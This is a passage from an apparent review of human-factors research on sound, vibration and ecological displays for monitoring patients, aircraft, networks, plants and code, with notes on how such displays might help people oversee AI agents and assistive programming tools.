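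People may not want to listen to a soundscape all day, even if it is effective. *Optimizing Aesthetics and Precision in Sonification for Peripheral Process-Monitoring* (Hermann, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2015) reports that users did not rate the sounds in an early version of a soundscape highly for aesthetics. The designers made a new version that gave up some function to suit long-term use. Other designers have borrowed from electronic dance music (EDM), as in *Real-time, EDM-inspired sonification of the activity of a supercomputer* (2026).

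### Why the patient-monitoring studies disagree

In *When is less more?* (Seagull, Wickens and Loeb, 2001), people without medical training monitored six vital signs of a simulated patient while doing a manual tracking task. They detected abnormal changes faster by sight than by sound, but their tracking suffered least when they monitored by sound alone and most when they used sight and sound together. Some found it hard to reconcile what they saw with what they heard.

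Watson and Sanderson (2004) had more success with a sonification of a patient's breathing. It played a higher tone on each breath in and a lower one on each breath out, so the pace of the tones matched the breathing rate. Their loudness followed the flow of gas, and their pitch followed the amount of carbon dioxide breathed out. The measurements come from a carbon dioxide sensor and a flowmeter, as Sanderson and Watson (2006) explain in *Method and means of physiological monitoring using sonification*. Anaesthetists monitoring with these sounds stayed accurate about the patient's state, and they did slightly better at arithmetic than when they monitored by sight.

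Expertise is one possible reason for the difference. Watson and Sanderson also tested people who were not anaesthetists, and these participants behaved more like the volunteers in the earlier study, doing one task better and the other worse. But Loeb and Fitch (2002) found that anaesthetists, too, were less accurate with sound than with a visual display. Their scenarios lasted two minutes, compared with ten in Watson and Sanderson's experiment, so the anaesthetists had less time to understand the patient's condition.

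Response bias, meaning how readily a person reports a change, can also make one display look better than another. Researchers can separate it from the ability to detect changes with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one listener catches 90% of changes but reports a change in 30% of the periods without one, while another catches 70% and gives false alarms in 10%. Both have a d′ of 1.8, so they hear changes equally well and differ only in how willing they are to report them. Watson and Sanderson found that this response bias accounted for some of the apparent differences in sonification's effectiveness. It might also explain part of why detection by sound was slow in the study by Seagull and colleagues, since a cautious listener takes longer to respond, but it does not easily explain why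 tracking suffered less with sound.

The position of the second task may matter too. In both studies the patient's readings and the second task were on the same screen, so people who monitored by sight barely had to move their eyes. A later experiment at the University of Queensland removed that advantage by putting the patient monitor behind the participants. Forty students without medical training judged whether sums were correct, with a new sum every 2.5 or 5 seconds. Depending on their group, they monitored the patient by turning round to look, by listening, or by doing both.

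Students who only listened answered questions about the patient fastest, and hearing the patient's breathing also helped students respond to the sums faster. But students who could hear the breathing were less accurate about the patient than those who could only see it on the monitor. Moving the monitor seems to have removed sight's advantage in speed but not in accuracy. Even the change in speed is uncertain, because these students spoke their answers, while people in the study by Seagull and colleagues pressed buttons.

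One scenario also showed that an expected sound can alert people by stopping. When the simulated patient's breathing failed and the breathing tones stopped, students who had been relying on the tones began looking at the monitor more.

Expertise is the most convincing explanation of why Watson and Sanderson's anaesthetists stayed accurate, because the non-anaesthetists in the same research did worse. A designer who tests a new sonification on beginners for a few minutes could therefore reject one that would work well for trained staff. The poor tracking with sight and sound together is harder to reconcile with the factory experiment, where adding sound to a display helped. The main task may explain the difference, since a person can safely pause a sum for a moment but not a tracking task.

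### Vibrations that announce a change

Aircraft automation can switch modes without a command from the pilot, and the aircraft's later behavior may surprise a pilot who missed the switch. Sklar and Sarter's *Good vibrations* (1999) tested whether vibration would help pilots notice these changes. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator in three groups. One group was alerted to the changes by the usual visual indicator, another by a vibration on the wrist, and the third by both.

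Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the visual group noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. For one type of event, pilots with the vibration responded in about two seconds, compared with five for the visual group. For most other events, they responded about one second faster. Sarter adds in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest, and that the vibrations did not harm their flying or their detection of other aircraft.

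The vibration also indicated the type of change, coming on the inner side of the wrist for one type and the outer side for another. Pilots misidentified 7 of 168 changes, or about 4%. In a companion experiment with coloured cues at the edge of vision, they misidentified only 1 of 576 but missed many altogether. Vibration was therefore better for noticing a change, though colour was probably better for identifying it.

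Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm that received it was busy with the controls. Wearers can also misread a more complicated message when they are busy with another task. In *Supporting Timesharing and Interruption Management Through Multimodal Information Presentation*, Ho, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) report that students who counted pulses during an air-traffic task were correct 78% of the time by ear, 57% by touch and 27% by sight. A wristband may therefore work better for a single buzz than for a rhythm that the wearer has to count.

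People can also miss tactile signals through change blindness, in which they fail to notice a large change because something else happens at the same moment. Lu and Sarter tested this in *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task* with 20 students who supervised nine simulated drone feeds. Motors on each student's back were arranged like the feeds on the screen. One motor pulsed for several seconds, and the student had to report whether the pulses became stronger.

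With no disturbance, students detected 85% of these changes when that was their only task, and 96% when they were also searching the video for soldiers and tanks. They detected only 48% when all the motors went off briefly at the moment of the change, and 52% when only some of them did. Brief disturbances on the screen did not cause a similar drop in detection of the tactile changes.

An overseer could have the same problem if a phone buzzed in their pocket just as a wristband began to vibrate harder. Lu and Sarter advise designers to allow for unexpected vibrations. One way would be to repeat the signal until the wearer acknowledges it. It may also help to start a new vibration elsewhere on the body, as Sklar and Sarter did, rather than strengthen one that is already running.

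### Muted sounds, merged streams and slow drift

Vickers describes Peep, an early network monitoring system that played recorded natural sounds to represent the state of a network. *Sonification of Network Traffic Flow for Monitoring and Situational Awareness* (Debashi and Vickers, 2017) presents SoNSTAR, a more detailed system that also uses natural sounds, by default those of a forest. Birdsong represents ordinary traffic. The user hears rain on a roof if one connection brings more than 20 requests and the network sends few replies, and thunder if it brings more than 300.

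Ten students tried to detect attacks with SoNSTAR, with text warnings from a standard program called Snort, and with both. They caught every attack under all three conditions, but raised seven false alarms with Snort, four with SoNSTAR and two with both. Everyone used the combination last, so practice may explain its lower count.

In an earlier experiment that Debashi and Vickers cite, network sounds did not improve performance. Musical notes represented each data packet's addresses and loudness represented its size, so listeners had to find the attack themselves. SoNSTAR uses rules to pick out suspicious traffic before anyone hears it, and much of its benefit may come from those rules rather than from the sound.

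SoNSTAR users can change its thresholds and mute individual sounds. This makes the soundscape easier to tolerate, but a person who mutes the thunder may later take its absence as a good sign. Listing the muted sounds on the screen would help, as would turning them all back on at the start of each shift.

Sounds from several sources can also merge. Simmons and colleagues had 50 people supervise four simulated robots exploring a room in a nuclear facility. Participants could learn the current levels of radiation, gas and heat only by ear. The designers tried playing the sounds of all four robots at once, but this was congested and stressful, especially when several robots were measuring the same hazard, so they let the user hear only one robot at a time.

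A listener who has chosen one robot can miss a change at another, as can someone glancing at six agents in turn. Simmons and colleagues partly solved this problem with alarms for any robot in danger. Because 12 alarms could have sounded at once, they synchronised the alarms and turned down all other sounds while the alarms played.

Half the participants heard abstract sounds, and the other half heard sounds that resembled the hazards, such as Geiger-counter clicks for radiation. Average mental workload was higher with the hazard-like sounds, at 69 out of 100, than with the abstract ones, at 54. But six of the 15 people in the abstract group who left comments found their sounds hard to tell apart, and none of the 15 who left comments in the other group had that complaint.

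Most participants in both groups disagreed that they would be happy to hear the sounds all day at work (77% of those with the abstract sounds and 58% of those with the more realistic ones). The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Workers who feel this way are likely to switch the sounds off.

Slow drift is harder to notice than a muted or merged sound because every note seems normal. If the reactor warms by 0.1°C a minute and the system plays a note every five seconds, each note is one two-hundredth of a semitone higher than the last, which is too small a difference to hear. The reactor reaches its upper limit after 20 minutes, and by then the listener may have adjusted to the rising pitch without noticing.

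If the system played a fixed 440 Hz note before each reading, the listener could compare the two directly, hearing a gap of 1.2 semitones at the limit. The designer could also magnify small differences. Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues describe an earlier "auditory magnification loupe" that turned irregularities in heart rhythm, too small to hear as rhythm, into changes of pitch. For the reactor, a second sound could represent the temperature change over the previous 20 minutes, rising by an octave for a difference of 2°C.

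## Designing a display around the decision instead of the instrument

The simplest display to build gives each sensor its own gauge or pitch and leaves the overseer to work out what the readings mean. A designer can instead start from what the overseer has to decide, such as whether a patient needs more oxygen now, and make that easy to see or hear. Researchers have compared the two approaches for hospitals and control rooms, with both displays using the same sense. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories and simulators, and none involved AI systems. Displays designed around a decision usually did better, though the size of the advantage varied widely.

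### A pitch for every percentage point

Anaesthetists depend on the sound of the pulse oximeter because they look at the patient monitor for only about 5 to 30% of an operation, as Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2019) note in *Design and Evaluation of a New Auditory Display for the Pulse Oximeter*. They have to judge the patient's oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Paterson and colleagues divide saturation into a target range (97 to 100%), a low range (90 to 96%) and a critical range (80 to 89%). An anaesthetist needs to know which range the patient is in and when that changes.

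The conventional tone has a pitch for every percentage point but nothing to mark the ranges. In the version that Paterson and colleagues tested, the frequency falls from 950 Hz at 100% to 150 Hz at 80% on a logarithmic scale, so each percentage point lowers the pitch by the same amount:

12 × log₂(950 / 150) / 20 ≈ 1.6 semitones

People can easily hear a step of that size between one beep and the next. But a harmless drop from 99% to 98% lowers the pitch as much as a drop from 97% to 96%, which takes the patient out of the target range. To tell the two drops apart, a listener has to keep track of every step or recognise a frequency without a reference note, which very few people can do.

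Oximeters also differ in the pitch they use for the same reading. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* (Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 21 models in which the tone for 100% ranged from 479 to 921 Hz. On the scale above, 479 Hz would mean about 93%, so a beep that signals a healthy patient on one machine could signal low oxygen on another.

Riveros Perez and colleagues also tested how well 60 anaesthetists, nurse anaesthetists and trainees could estimate saturation from recorded beeps in a quiet room. The clinicians' estimates were wrong by an average of 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points when saturation stayed at 100%, and by more than 3.5 points when saturation and heart rate fell together. The target range covers only four values, so an error of that size can easily lead a clinician to place a patient in the wrong range. The researchers recommend training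 clinicians to recognise the pitches and widening the steps between them.

### Marking the boundaries

Larger steps did not help much in *Novel Pulse Oximetry Sonifications for Neonatal Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, by Hinckfuss, Sanderson and colleagues (2016). They were designing for newborn babies on extra oxygen, whose saturation should stay between 90 and 95%. Remaining above or below that range increases the risk of blindness, organ damage and death. People without clinical training identified the range correctly 55% of the time when the steps were larger outside it and 52% of the time with the conventional tone, which was not a significant difference.

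A reference tone worked much better in a second experiment. A fixed note from the middle of the target range played before every fourth beep whenever saturation was outside the range. Accuracy was 85%, compared with 60% for the conventional tone. The note gave listeners something to compare the beeps with, as in the reactor example, but it was also an alert, because it played only when saturation was out of range. The experiment cannot show which mattered more.

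Another solution is to change the character of the beep at each boundary. Paterson and colleagues kept the falling pitch but added tremolo, a rapid wavering in loudness, to every beep below the target range. In the critical range they also added higher harmonics, which make a sound brighter and sharper. A smooth beep means that saturation is on target, a wavering beep that it is low, and a sharp, wavering beep that it is critical.

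Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2016) tested this design in *The effectiveness of pulse oximetry sonification enhanced with tremolo and brightness*. Half of their 76 students heard the conventional tone and half heard the enhanced one, in 30-second trials. The median student identified the final saturation range 80% of the time with the conventional tone and 100% with the enhanced one. The median student noticed when saturation entered or left the target range 60% of the time with the conventional tone and 100% with the enhanced one. The least accurate student with the enhanced tone identified the range 80% of the time, as often as the median student with the conventional tone.

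Tremolo also works for monitoring newborns, whose oxygen saturation can be too high as well as too low. In *Improving the detectability of oxygen saturation level targets for preterm neonates*, Deschamps, Sanderson and colleagues (2016) found that listeners identified which range saturation was in 94% of the time with tremolo, 81% with a reference tone and 52% with pitch alone. The reference tone did not confuse them about whether saturation was rising or falling, which had been a worry.

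These gains seem to depend more on placing the changes in sound where the decisions lie than on adding detail. *Smooth or Stepped?* (Collett, Salisbury and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 79 people who had no clinical training. One group heard effects that changed abruptly at the two boundaries, and the other heard effects that changed a little with every percentage point. People judged the exact value to within one point 54% of the time with the stepped version and 48% with the gradual one, even though the gradual one contained more information about that value. This may be because a listener who knows that saturation has just crossed 97% can count from there. The stepped version's advantage was larger still for identifying ranges and noticing when they changed.

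### From a quiet room to a simulated operation

The students only had to listen. Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues made the task harder in *Comparison of Standard and Enhanced Pulse Oximeter Auditory Displays of Oxygen Saturation*, where 25 anaesthetists and 28 people without clinical training used both tones. While monitoring, participants checked sums and listened for spoken keywords such as "blood", with operating-room noise and songs playing in the background. They noticed changes after 2.4 seconds with the enhanced tone and 8.7 seconds with the standard one, which included an alarm at 89%.

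The anaesthetists were no more accurate than the other participants. Interns did worst in the experiment by Riveros Perez and colleagues, so experience may help a little, but years of hearing the standard tone evidently do not teach people to interpret it well. Deliberate training might help more.

The most realistic test is *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display*, by Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2020). In a simulated operating theatre, 20 experienced anaesthetists supervised an actor playing a junior colleague through two airway operations, one with each tone. They also had to deal with paperwork and frequent interruptions. They noticed changes into and out of the target range after 3.3 seconds with the enhanced tone and 27.4 seconds with the standard one.

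| Setting | Listeners | Changes noticed: standard tone | Changes noticed: enhanced tone | Range identified: standard tone | Range identified: enhanced tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room, no other task | 76 students | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Sums, keywords and noise | 25 anaesthetists, 28 others | 57% | 87% | 76% | 86% |
| Simulated operation | 20 anaesthetists | 73% | 100% | 57% | 100% |

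The advantage in noticing changes was 40 percentage points in the quiet room and 27 in the simulator, about two-thirds as large. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differed. The range scores are harder to compare because the anaesthetists in the simulator had to name the range only after it had changed.

The simulator was unrealistic because its screen showed the patient's other vital signs but not the saturation number, so the anaesthetists could not check what they had heard. If an anaesthetist in a real operation glanced at that number every 30 seconds, they would discover a change after 15 seconds on average, even if they learned nothing from the standard tone. The enhanced tone would then save about 12 seconds rather than 24. It would still save the full 24 seconds when the anaesthetist was inserting a breathing tube and could not look up.

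An ordinary alarm is a poor substitute for a better tone. In an earlier experiment described in Paterson and colleagues' 2019 paper, 100 people without clinical training each used one of five displays. Adding an alarm at 89% to the standard tone did not help them notice when saturation left the target range, because saturation had already fallen through the whole low range by the time the alarm sounded. People who had only the alarm, as some intensive-care staff do after switching off the beeps to reduce noise, did even worse.

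One of the five displays was a prototype for monitoring several patients at once. It replaced the beeps with a soft chirp every five seconds while saturation was on target, and switched to the enhanced tone when it was not. The chirp keeps the room quieter than a beep on every heartbeat and, unlike silence, shows that the monitor is still working. Both versions of the enhanced display beat the standard tone. However, people heard only one patient at a time, so the experiment did not test the chirp with several.

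### From melodies to heartbeats

Older hospital alarms, like the conventional oximeter tone, made listeners rely on pitch alone. The 2006 and 2012 versions of IEC 60601-1-8, an international safety standard for medical devices, specified eight short melodies for different kinds of problem. Edworthy and colleagues explain that all eight had the same rhythm of three notes followed by two, the same timbre and the same octave range. Nurses could tell an oxygen problem from a heart problem only by the pattern of pitches, and in tests, people found the melodies very hard to learn and remember.

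Poor loudspeakers in older medical devices were partly responsible. But the melodies were more alike than the technology required, according to Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025) in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*.

A 2020 amendment to the standard replaced the melodies with auditory icons, such as a heartbeat for a cardiovascular problem. Each icon comes with a "pointer", a burst of five fast pulses for a high-priority alarm or three slower ones for medium priority. A nurse can therefore hear what kind of problem has occurred and how urgent it is. Edworthy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people recognised 80% of the new icons after hearing them once and at least 95% after a few times.

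Their own experiment tested whether this advantage lasts when people are busy. Each of the 83 volunteers learned three sounds, either icons or variations on a five-note general alarm from the old standard. Some learned them as signs of a breathing, oxygen or technical problem, and others as the first, second and third alarm. The volunteers then identified the alarms while doing the memory task with letters, in three scenarios of about four minutes each.

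People who heard icons correctly identified about 10.7 alarms on average, compared with 9.6 for those who heard tones. If these figures are for a scenario with 12 alarms, like the first one, that is about 89% compared with 80%. They also responded about 0.7 seconds faster and did not do significantly worse on the letters.

The icons worked just as well for people who had learned them only as first, second and third. This suggests that they were easier to identify mainly because they sounded so different from one another, rather than because they resembled the clinical problems. The resemblance may have helped with the letters, on which people who learned the icons as clinical problems scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.52 in the other three groups.

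The volunteers, mostly students of about 20, took part online and had only three sounds to learn. The experiment therefore shows little about a nurse who works among many devices and hears false alarms all day. Edworthy and colleagues expect the icons' advantage to grow with the number of alarms, because a larger set of similar tones would be even harder to tell apart. They also point out that many devices use the same general alarm for every problem, so even the three variations would be an improvement.

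An alarm designed around a nurse's decision also has to be acceptable to everyone else who can hear it. Spoken alarms, and speeded-up speech known as "spearcons", have outperformed auditory icons in some experiments, but the committees that revised the standard rejected speech, partly because they would have had to choose a language and partly because patients and visitors would understand it too.

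### Drawing the process instead of its gauges

The best-known attempt to do the same for sight is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for plants such as power stations. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (1990), they criticise control rooms that give every sensor its own indicator. They imagine a person tying a shoe with two robotic arms and seeing only 15 meters, which show the position of each arm, each lace and the shoe in three dimensions. The person still has to work out whether the laces have crossed, and would struggle to notice that one had snapped.

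Their alternative begins with an analysis of the plant rather than a list of its sensors. The designer describes the plant at several levels, starting with its purpose, then the physical laws that govern it, the functions that serve its purpose, and finally the components and their layout. For any item, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below shows how it works. The designer then draws these relationships as shapes whose geometry follows the physical laws, and lets operators control the plant through the drawing, for example by dragging a marker to open a valve.

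Vicente and Rasmussen worked this out for DURESS, a simulated plant with two water tanks. Operators must keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C while supplying as much water as customers demand. A conventional diagram shows the pipes, valves, pumps and heaters. The ecological display adds the flows and the balances of water and energy, starting with this equation for the volume V in a tank:

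dV/dt = (inflow − outflow) / density

The screen shows the tank as a funnel. The width of the top represents the inflow, the width of the bottom the outflow, and the height the volume. If 6 kilograms of water enter each second and 8 leave, the funnel is wider at the bottom, and the operator can see that the level should be falling. At that rate, a net loss of about 2 litres a second, a tank holding 600 litres would be empty in five minutes.

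A second drawing deals with temperature T, which depends on the stored energy E, the volume, the density ρ and the heat capacity c of water:

T = E / (V × ρ × c)

The display shows this as a diagonal line that turns when the volume changes. A horizontal line runs from the energy level to the diagonal, and a vertical line drops from there to the temperature scale. If the temperature changes unexpectedly and the diagonal has turned, the operator should look for a problem with the water. If the diagonal has not turned, the problem is in the heat supply or the heat leaving the tank.

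Such a display can reveal faults its designer never listed. If a tank leaks, the measured inflow and outflow may still match, so the sides of the funnel are vertical, which means the level should be steady. But the operator can see the level falling. With separate gauges, they would have to compare three numbers to discover the same contradiction.

The method can reveal only what the designer has thought to include. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge this with the example of the shoe, where lace tension would become important if a lace broke, although nobody had put it on the display. What a display needs to include also depends on the timescale of the decision. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes two cockpit displays. One helps pilots avoid hitting the ground, so it has to allow for the seconds an aircraft takes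 to pull up. The other helps them plan a whole flight, so it can leave those seconds out.

Designers of displays for AI agents could use this method for tasks with fixed constraints. If an agent has to fill 200 rows of a spreadsheet, the rows it has filled, skipped and not yet reached must add up to 200. A bar showing these three counts would fall short if any rows were missing. This idea is untested, and the bar would not show that the agent had filled the rows with figures for the wrong year.

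### Ecological displays in the control room

Results from simulated plants are mostly favourable. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment with a later version of DURESS. People using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner than people using a conventional piping diagram, although individuals differed a great deal. The reason for the advantage is less clear. In the original DURESS, the conventional diagram left out the flows and balances. If the later one did too, people may have benefited from the extra information rather than from seeing it as shapes.

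*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared professional operators' performance on a plant's existing displays and on two ecological ones. With a display based only on how the plant works, operators finished trials faster and made fewer control actions. Their diagnoses and overall scores improved only with a version that also drew on an analysis of their tasks. Showing how a process works may therefore not be enough if operators also need to know what to do next.

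*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports the most demanding test, which studied six licensed crews over three days in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew used three sets of displays: computerised versions of the plant's original panels, an improved set that included small trend graphs, and ecological displays. The plant's written procedures covered the fault in only half of the scenarios. An expert gave the operators points for doing what other experts had agreed in advance was best.

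The ecological displays had a clear advantage only when the procedures did not cover the fault and the first alarm had not yet sounded. Otherwise, they made little difference. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured the crews' awareness of the plant's state in the same study and also found an advantage only where the crews could not rely on procedures.

Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help operators deal with unfamiliar faults as well as detect them. They suggest that the stage after detection may have involved less problem-solving, since operators may have spent part of it carrying out plans they had already made. Using the same controls with every display may also have made operators behave similarly. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so operators needed the old ones for everything else. With just six crews, the experiment could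 easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Spotting an unfamiliar fault before any alarm sounds is one of the most valuable things an overseer can do, because no alarm or procedure exists for a problem that nobody foresaw. But operators may have to keep the old displays. Van Paassen and colleagues note that cockpit instruments and pilot training are so standardised that a new display must at first sit alongside the existing ones, which limits how much a designer can simplify.

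### Designers who test their own designs

A sceptic could say that new displays do better in these comparisons because their designers pick a weak alternative and measure exactly what the new display was built to convey. Much of the evidence is open to this criticism. Sanderson is an author of every test of an enhanced oximeter tone described here. The tones label the ranges, and the main question in most of the tests was which range the patient was in. Edworthy led the project that produced the new alarm sounds, and Lau and colleagues belonged to the research programme that designed the ecological displays. The expert scored the crews by watching them work, and so probably knew which display they were using.

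The conventional oximeter tone is a fair comparison in that hospitals use it. Riveros Perez and colleagues, who had no part in the redesign, also found that clinicians were poor at judging the conventional tone. Their results support the case against it, but they did not test the new tone, and other teams still need to do so. The new tone's benefit extends beyond what it labels directly. When the anaesthetists and other volunteers were asked for the exact saturation, they were right 66% of the time with the enhanced tone and 46% with the standard one.

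Gains have generally been smaller when the new display was compared with a better one. Collett and colleagues compared two enhanced tones, and the better one improved judgements of the exact value by only six percentage points. Shin and colleagues tested a new pointer for blood pressure alarms against their earlier design, which they had already shown to work. Accuracy rose from 80% to 90% among 45 clinicians and students who were placing pegs in a board at the same time. In the nuclear simulator, where one of the comparison displays was an improved version, the ecological design helped in one of four situations. These experiments are too different to combine, but a designer whose existing display is good should not expect the 40-point gain of the first oximeter study.

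A display built around one decision can also mislead someone who has to make a different one. On the adult version of the enhanced oximeter, a saturation of 98% produces the smooth beep that means all is well. For a premature baby on extra oxygen, 98% is too high and could lead to blindness if it continued. The conventional tone would not warn a nurse either, but it would not sound reassuring. A display with built-in decision boundaries therefore needs to show which boundaries are in force and make them easy to change when the patient changes.

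## Building for hearing from the start or adapting a visual tool

Blind computer users and the people who design for them have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether to adapt visual tools for listening or build new ones. Most of their evidence concerns menus, charts and programming, so applying it to oversight requires some inference. The evidence closest to oversight comes from a 2026 experiment in which programmers worked by ear with an AI coding assistant.

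### How a screen becomes a sequence

A screen reader usually reads a window from left to right and top to bottom, but users can skip parts of it. Perry (2022) explains in *Navigating Information Spaces Through a Novel Immersive 3D Audio Interface* that they can press Tab to move between links and buttons, and that they most often search a long web page by jumping from heading to heading. Many also speed up the voice.

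Screen readers depend on what programmers provide. Bergamino, Fioretti and colleagues (2025), in *Spatializing Screen Readers*, point out that unless developers label each control, the operating system typically detects only an empty window. Web pages have a further problem because a screen reader follows the order of the page's code. Harper, Eraslan and Yesilada (2019), in *It's All About the Message*, tracked the eyes of 40 sighted people on popular websites. On most pages, they found no significant correlation between code order and viewing order. Putting the main parts of a page in viewing order and giving each a heading reduced the time needed to reach them by ear, although these times came from a simulator rather than from blind users.

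Even a well-labelled screen is harder to search and compare when it is read aloud one item at a time. Suppose a dashboard has a row for each of six agents, with columns for status, progress, cost, last action and errors. A sighted overseer can spot a single red cell at a glance. A blind overseer needs half a minute to hear all 30 cells if each takes a second to speak. To find the agent that has spent the most, they also have to remember the highest figure so far while listening to the rest.

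A screen reader also loses the spatial relations in a visual display. *TapNav* (Gonzalez Penuela, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scatter plot of New York apartments by size and rent. A screen reader can speak each apartment's address, size and rent, but the listener would struggle to notice a cluster of large, cheap apartments.

### Translating the screen, its objects or the program's data

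*Nonvisual Presentation of Graphical User Interfaces* (Mynatt and Weber, 1994) compares two early systems for blind users, GUIB and Mercator. GUIB, a project with partners in six European countries, kept the layout of the screen. Its braille display had 25 lines of 80 characters, enough for a whole screen at the time. Users could find a window by its position and click on an item by pressing a key at the spot they were reading.

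Mercator, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, replaced the screen layout with a tree of the interface's menus, dialogue boxes and buttons, which users explored from the keyboard. Its designers reasoned that windows overlap only because screens are small, so a listener gains nothing from hearing about the overlap. A window sounded like a tap on glass, a text field like an old typewriter, and an unavailable item like a muffled version of its usual sound. People in a trial learned these sounds readily but at first found it frustrating to work out what they meant. *Providing access to graphical user interfaces* (Edwards, Mynatt and Stockton, 1994) describes the principle as translating what an interface means rather than how the computer draws it.

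The GUIB and Mercator teams both wanted blind and sighted colleagues to be able to work together. A command-line version of a program might be easier to turn into speech, but a blind user would then have a different mental model of the program from a sighted colleague, and the two could not explain to each other how to do a task. With GUIB and Mercator, they could even use the same program at the same time.

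Mynatt and Weber also had practical reasons to translate. They thought it nearly useless to make programs accessible one by one, because new ones appear every day. Blind users needed a way to build on tools they already knew. Special hardware is often too expensive, so Mercator added only a speech synthesiser to an ordinary computer.

The computer scientist T. V. Raman had used screen readers for five years when he proposed a different approach. He complained that a screen reader "speaks what is on the screen without conveying why it is there." His example is a calendar for January 1995, laid out as a table. A user who asks what day it is hears either a long string of numbers, with "pipe" for every vertical line, or just "one". To learn that January 1 was a Sunday, the user has to search for that column's heading.

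Raman's own system, Emacspeak, gets the date from the calendar program and says "Sunday, January 1, 1995". For a list of files, a screen reader would read out the string of dashes and letters that encodes each file's permissions, then its owner, size and date. Emacspeak instead speaks only the file's name, and the user can press Tab to hear the other details one by one, each with its label.

Raman built Emacspeak on top of Emacs, a text editor that people also use for email, web browsing and managing files. He attached short pieces of code to Emacs's existing commands without having to change the original program. For example, after the command for moving down a line runs, the added code speaks the new line. But Emacspeak works only inside Emacs, and according to its manual, context-specific speech comes from extensions written for particular applications. Mynatt and Weber wanted to avoid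 this program-by-program work.

The three systems differ mainly in what they translate. GUIB translated the layout, Mercator the objects in the interface, and Emacspeak the program's data. Working from the data lets a designer choose what is worth saying, but only in programs that the designer can extend. A company that runs its own agents could use their event logs to announce "Agent four is waiting for permission". An overseer who uses another company's closed dashboard may have to rely on a screen reader.

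### An auditory tool for programming with AI

In *LipCoder*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice when they designed a tool for visually impaired programmers. They could make it work with existing screen readers, which users already knew, or build their own screen reader and try out new sounds. They built their own but copied how people move through text with VoiceOver, the screen reader on Apple's computers. They also kept VoiceOver's voice, because visually impaired programmers in a pilot test found newer synthetic voices hard to follow. Those voices change intonation with the content, which was compared to text that keeps changing its font.

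LipCoder adds sounds for things that sighted programmers see. A male voice reads the keywords of the programming language. Two rising notes mark an opening bracket and two falling notes a closing one, and deeper indentation adds notes to a chord. The voice moves from left to right as it reads a line. When the programmer presses Enter, a major chord means the line is valid and a minor chord means it has a syntax error. LipCoder also uses a language model to summarise files and errors, respond to spoken requests such as "go to the function that loads the data", and write code.

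In mid-2025, five programmers, three of them blind and two with low vision, compared LipCoder with a common set-up of the code editor VSCode, the AI assistant Copilot and VoiceOver. With each, they did a basic programming task, a data-analysis task and a debugging task, with up to 15 minutes per task. Twenty sighted programmers then followed the same procedure. A ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100 measured usability, and NASA-TLX measured workload.

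| Measure | Visually impaired: usual tools | Visually impaired: LipCoder | Sighted: usual tools | Sighted: LipCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (higher is better) | 41.2 | 68.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 46.9 | 29.8 | 40.5 | 38.8 |
| Minutes per task | 11.0 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 98.7% | 74.3% | 81.3% |

After Kim and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant in either group. For the visually impaired programmers, this is little evidence that the tools were equally good, because a test that uses only the ranks of five people's differences cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five prefer the same tool. Their p-values for usability were 0.06 before correction, about as low as such a small experiment could produce.

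The differences in performance are less impressive. Accuracy improved only on the basic tasks, where it rose from 52% to 96%, with large differences between people. Everyone was fully accurate on the other tasks with both tools, and debugging took slightly longer with LipCoder.

It is also unclear how much the new sounds contributed. The visually impaired programmers rated the usefulness of the keyword voices at 3.4 out of 7, the indentation notes at 4.2, the bracket notes at 5.2 and the moving voice at 5.8. Every other feature scored at least 6.2, including the chord after Enter, and code generation scored 7. Much of LipCoder's appeal may therefore come from spoken commands and short summaries, which designers could also add to an adapted tool.

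One of the five programmers, who had low vision, said the keyword voices made long passages of code less tiring, but the other four found them redundant or distracting. A blind programmer who used VSCode, Copilot and VoiceOver every day said that setup was still better for reviewing the AI's suggestions closely, because he could move back and forth through the text. Close review is a large part of overseeing an AI coding assistant, so a tool that relies on spoken summaries should also let people read the original text.

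The sighted programmers saw little use in sounds that repeated what they could see. They found the keyword voices and the moving voice distracting, and several said that reading was faster than listening. But they liked sounds that added information. The bracket and indentation notes alerted them to mistakes they were about to overlook, short error summaries helped them understand faster, and progress sounds would let them leave the desk during a long job. These preferences fit peripheral monitoring better than direct monitoring.

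### Placing sounds around the listener

Three-dimensional sound seems a promising way to restore the layout that a screen reader loses. A program can make each item seem to come from a different direction, so a listener might find an item by turning towards it instead of waiting to hear it in a list. Perry tested a purpose-built menu of this kind at the University of Idaho. Three items played at once, in alternating male and female voices, from a half-circle around the listener. A virtual reality headset tracked the listener's head and made the item straight ahead the loudest.

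Sixteen people with no visual deficits searched for items using this menu, a simulated screen reader, and an ordinary visual menu. Each menu held 64 items, arranged either in eight groups of eight or in three levels with four choices at each.

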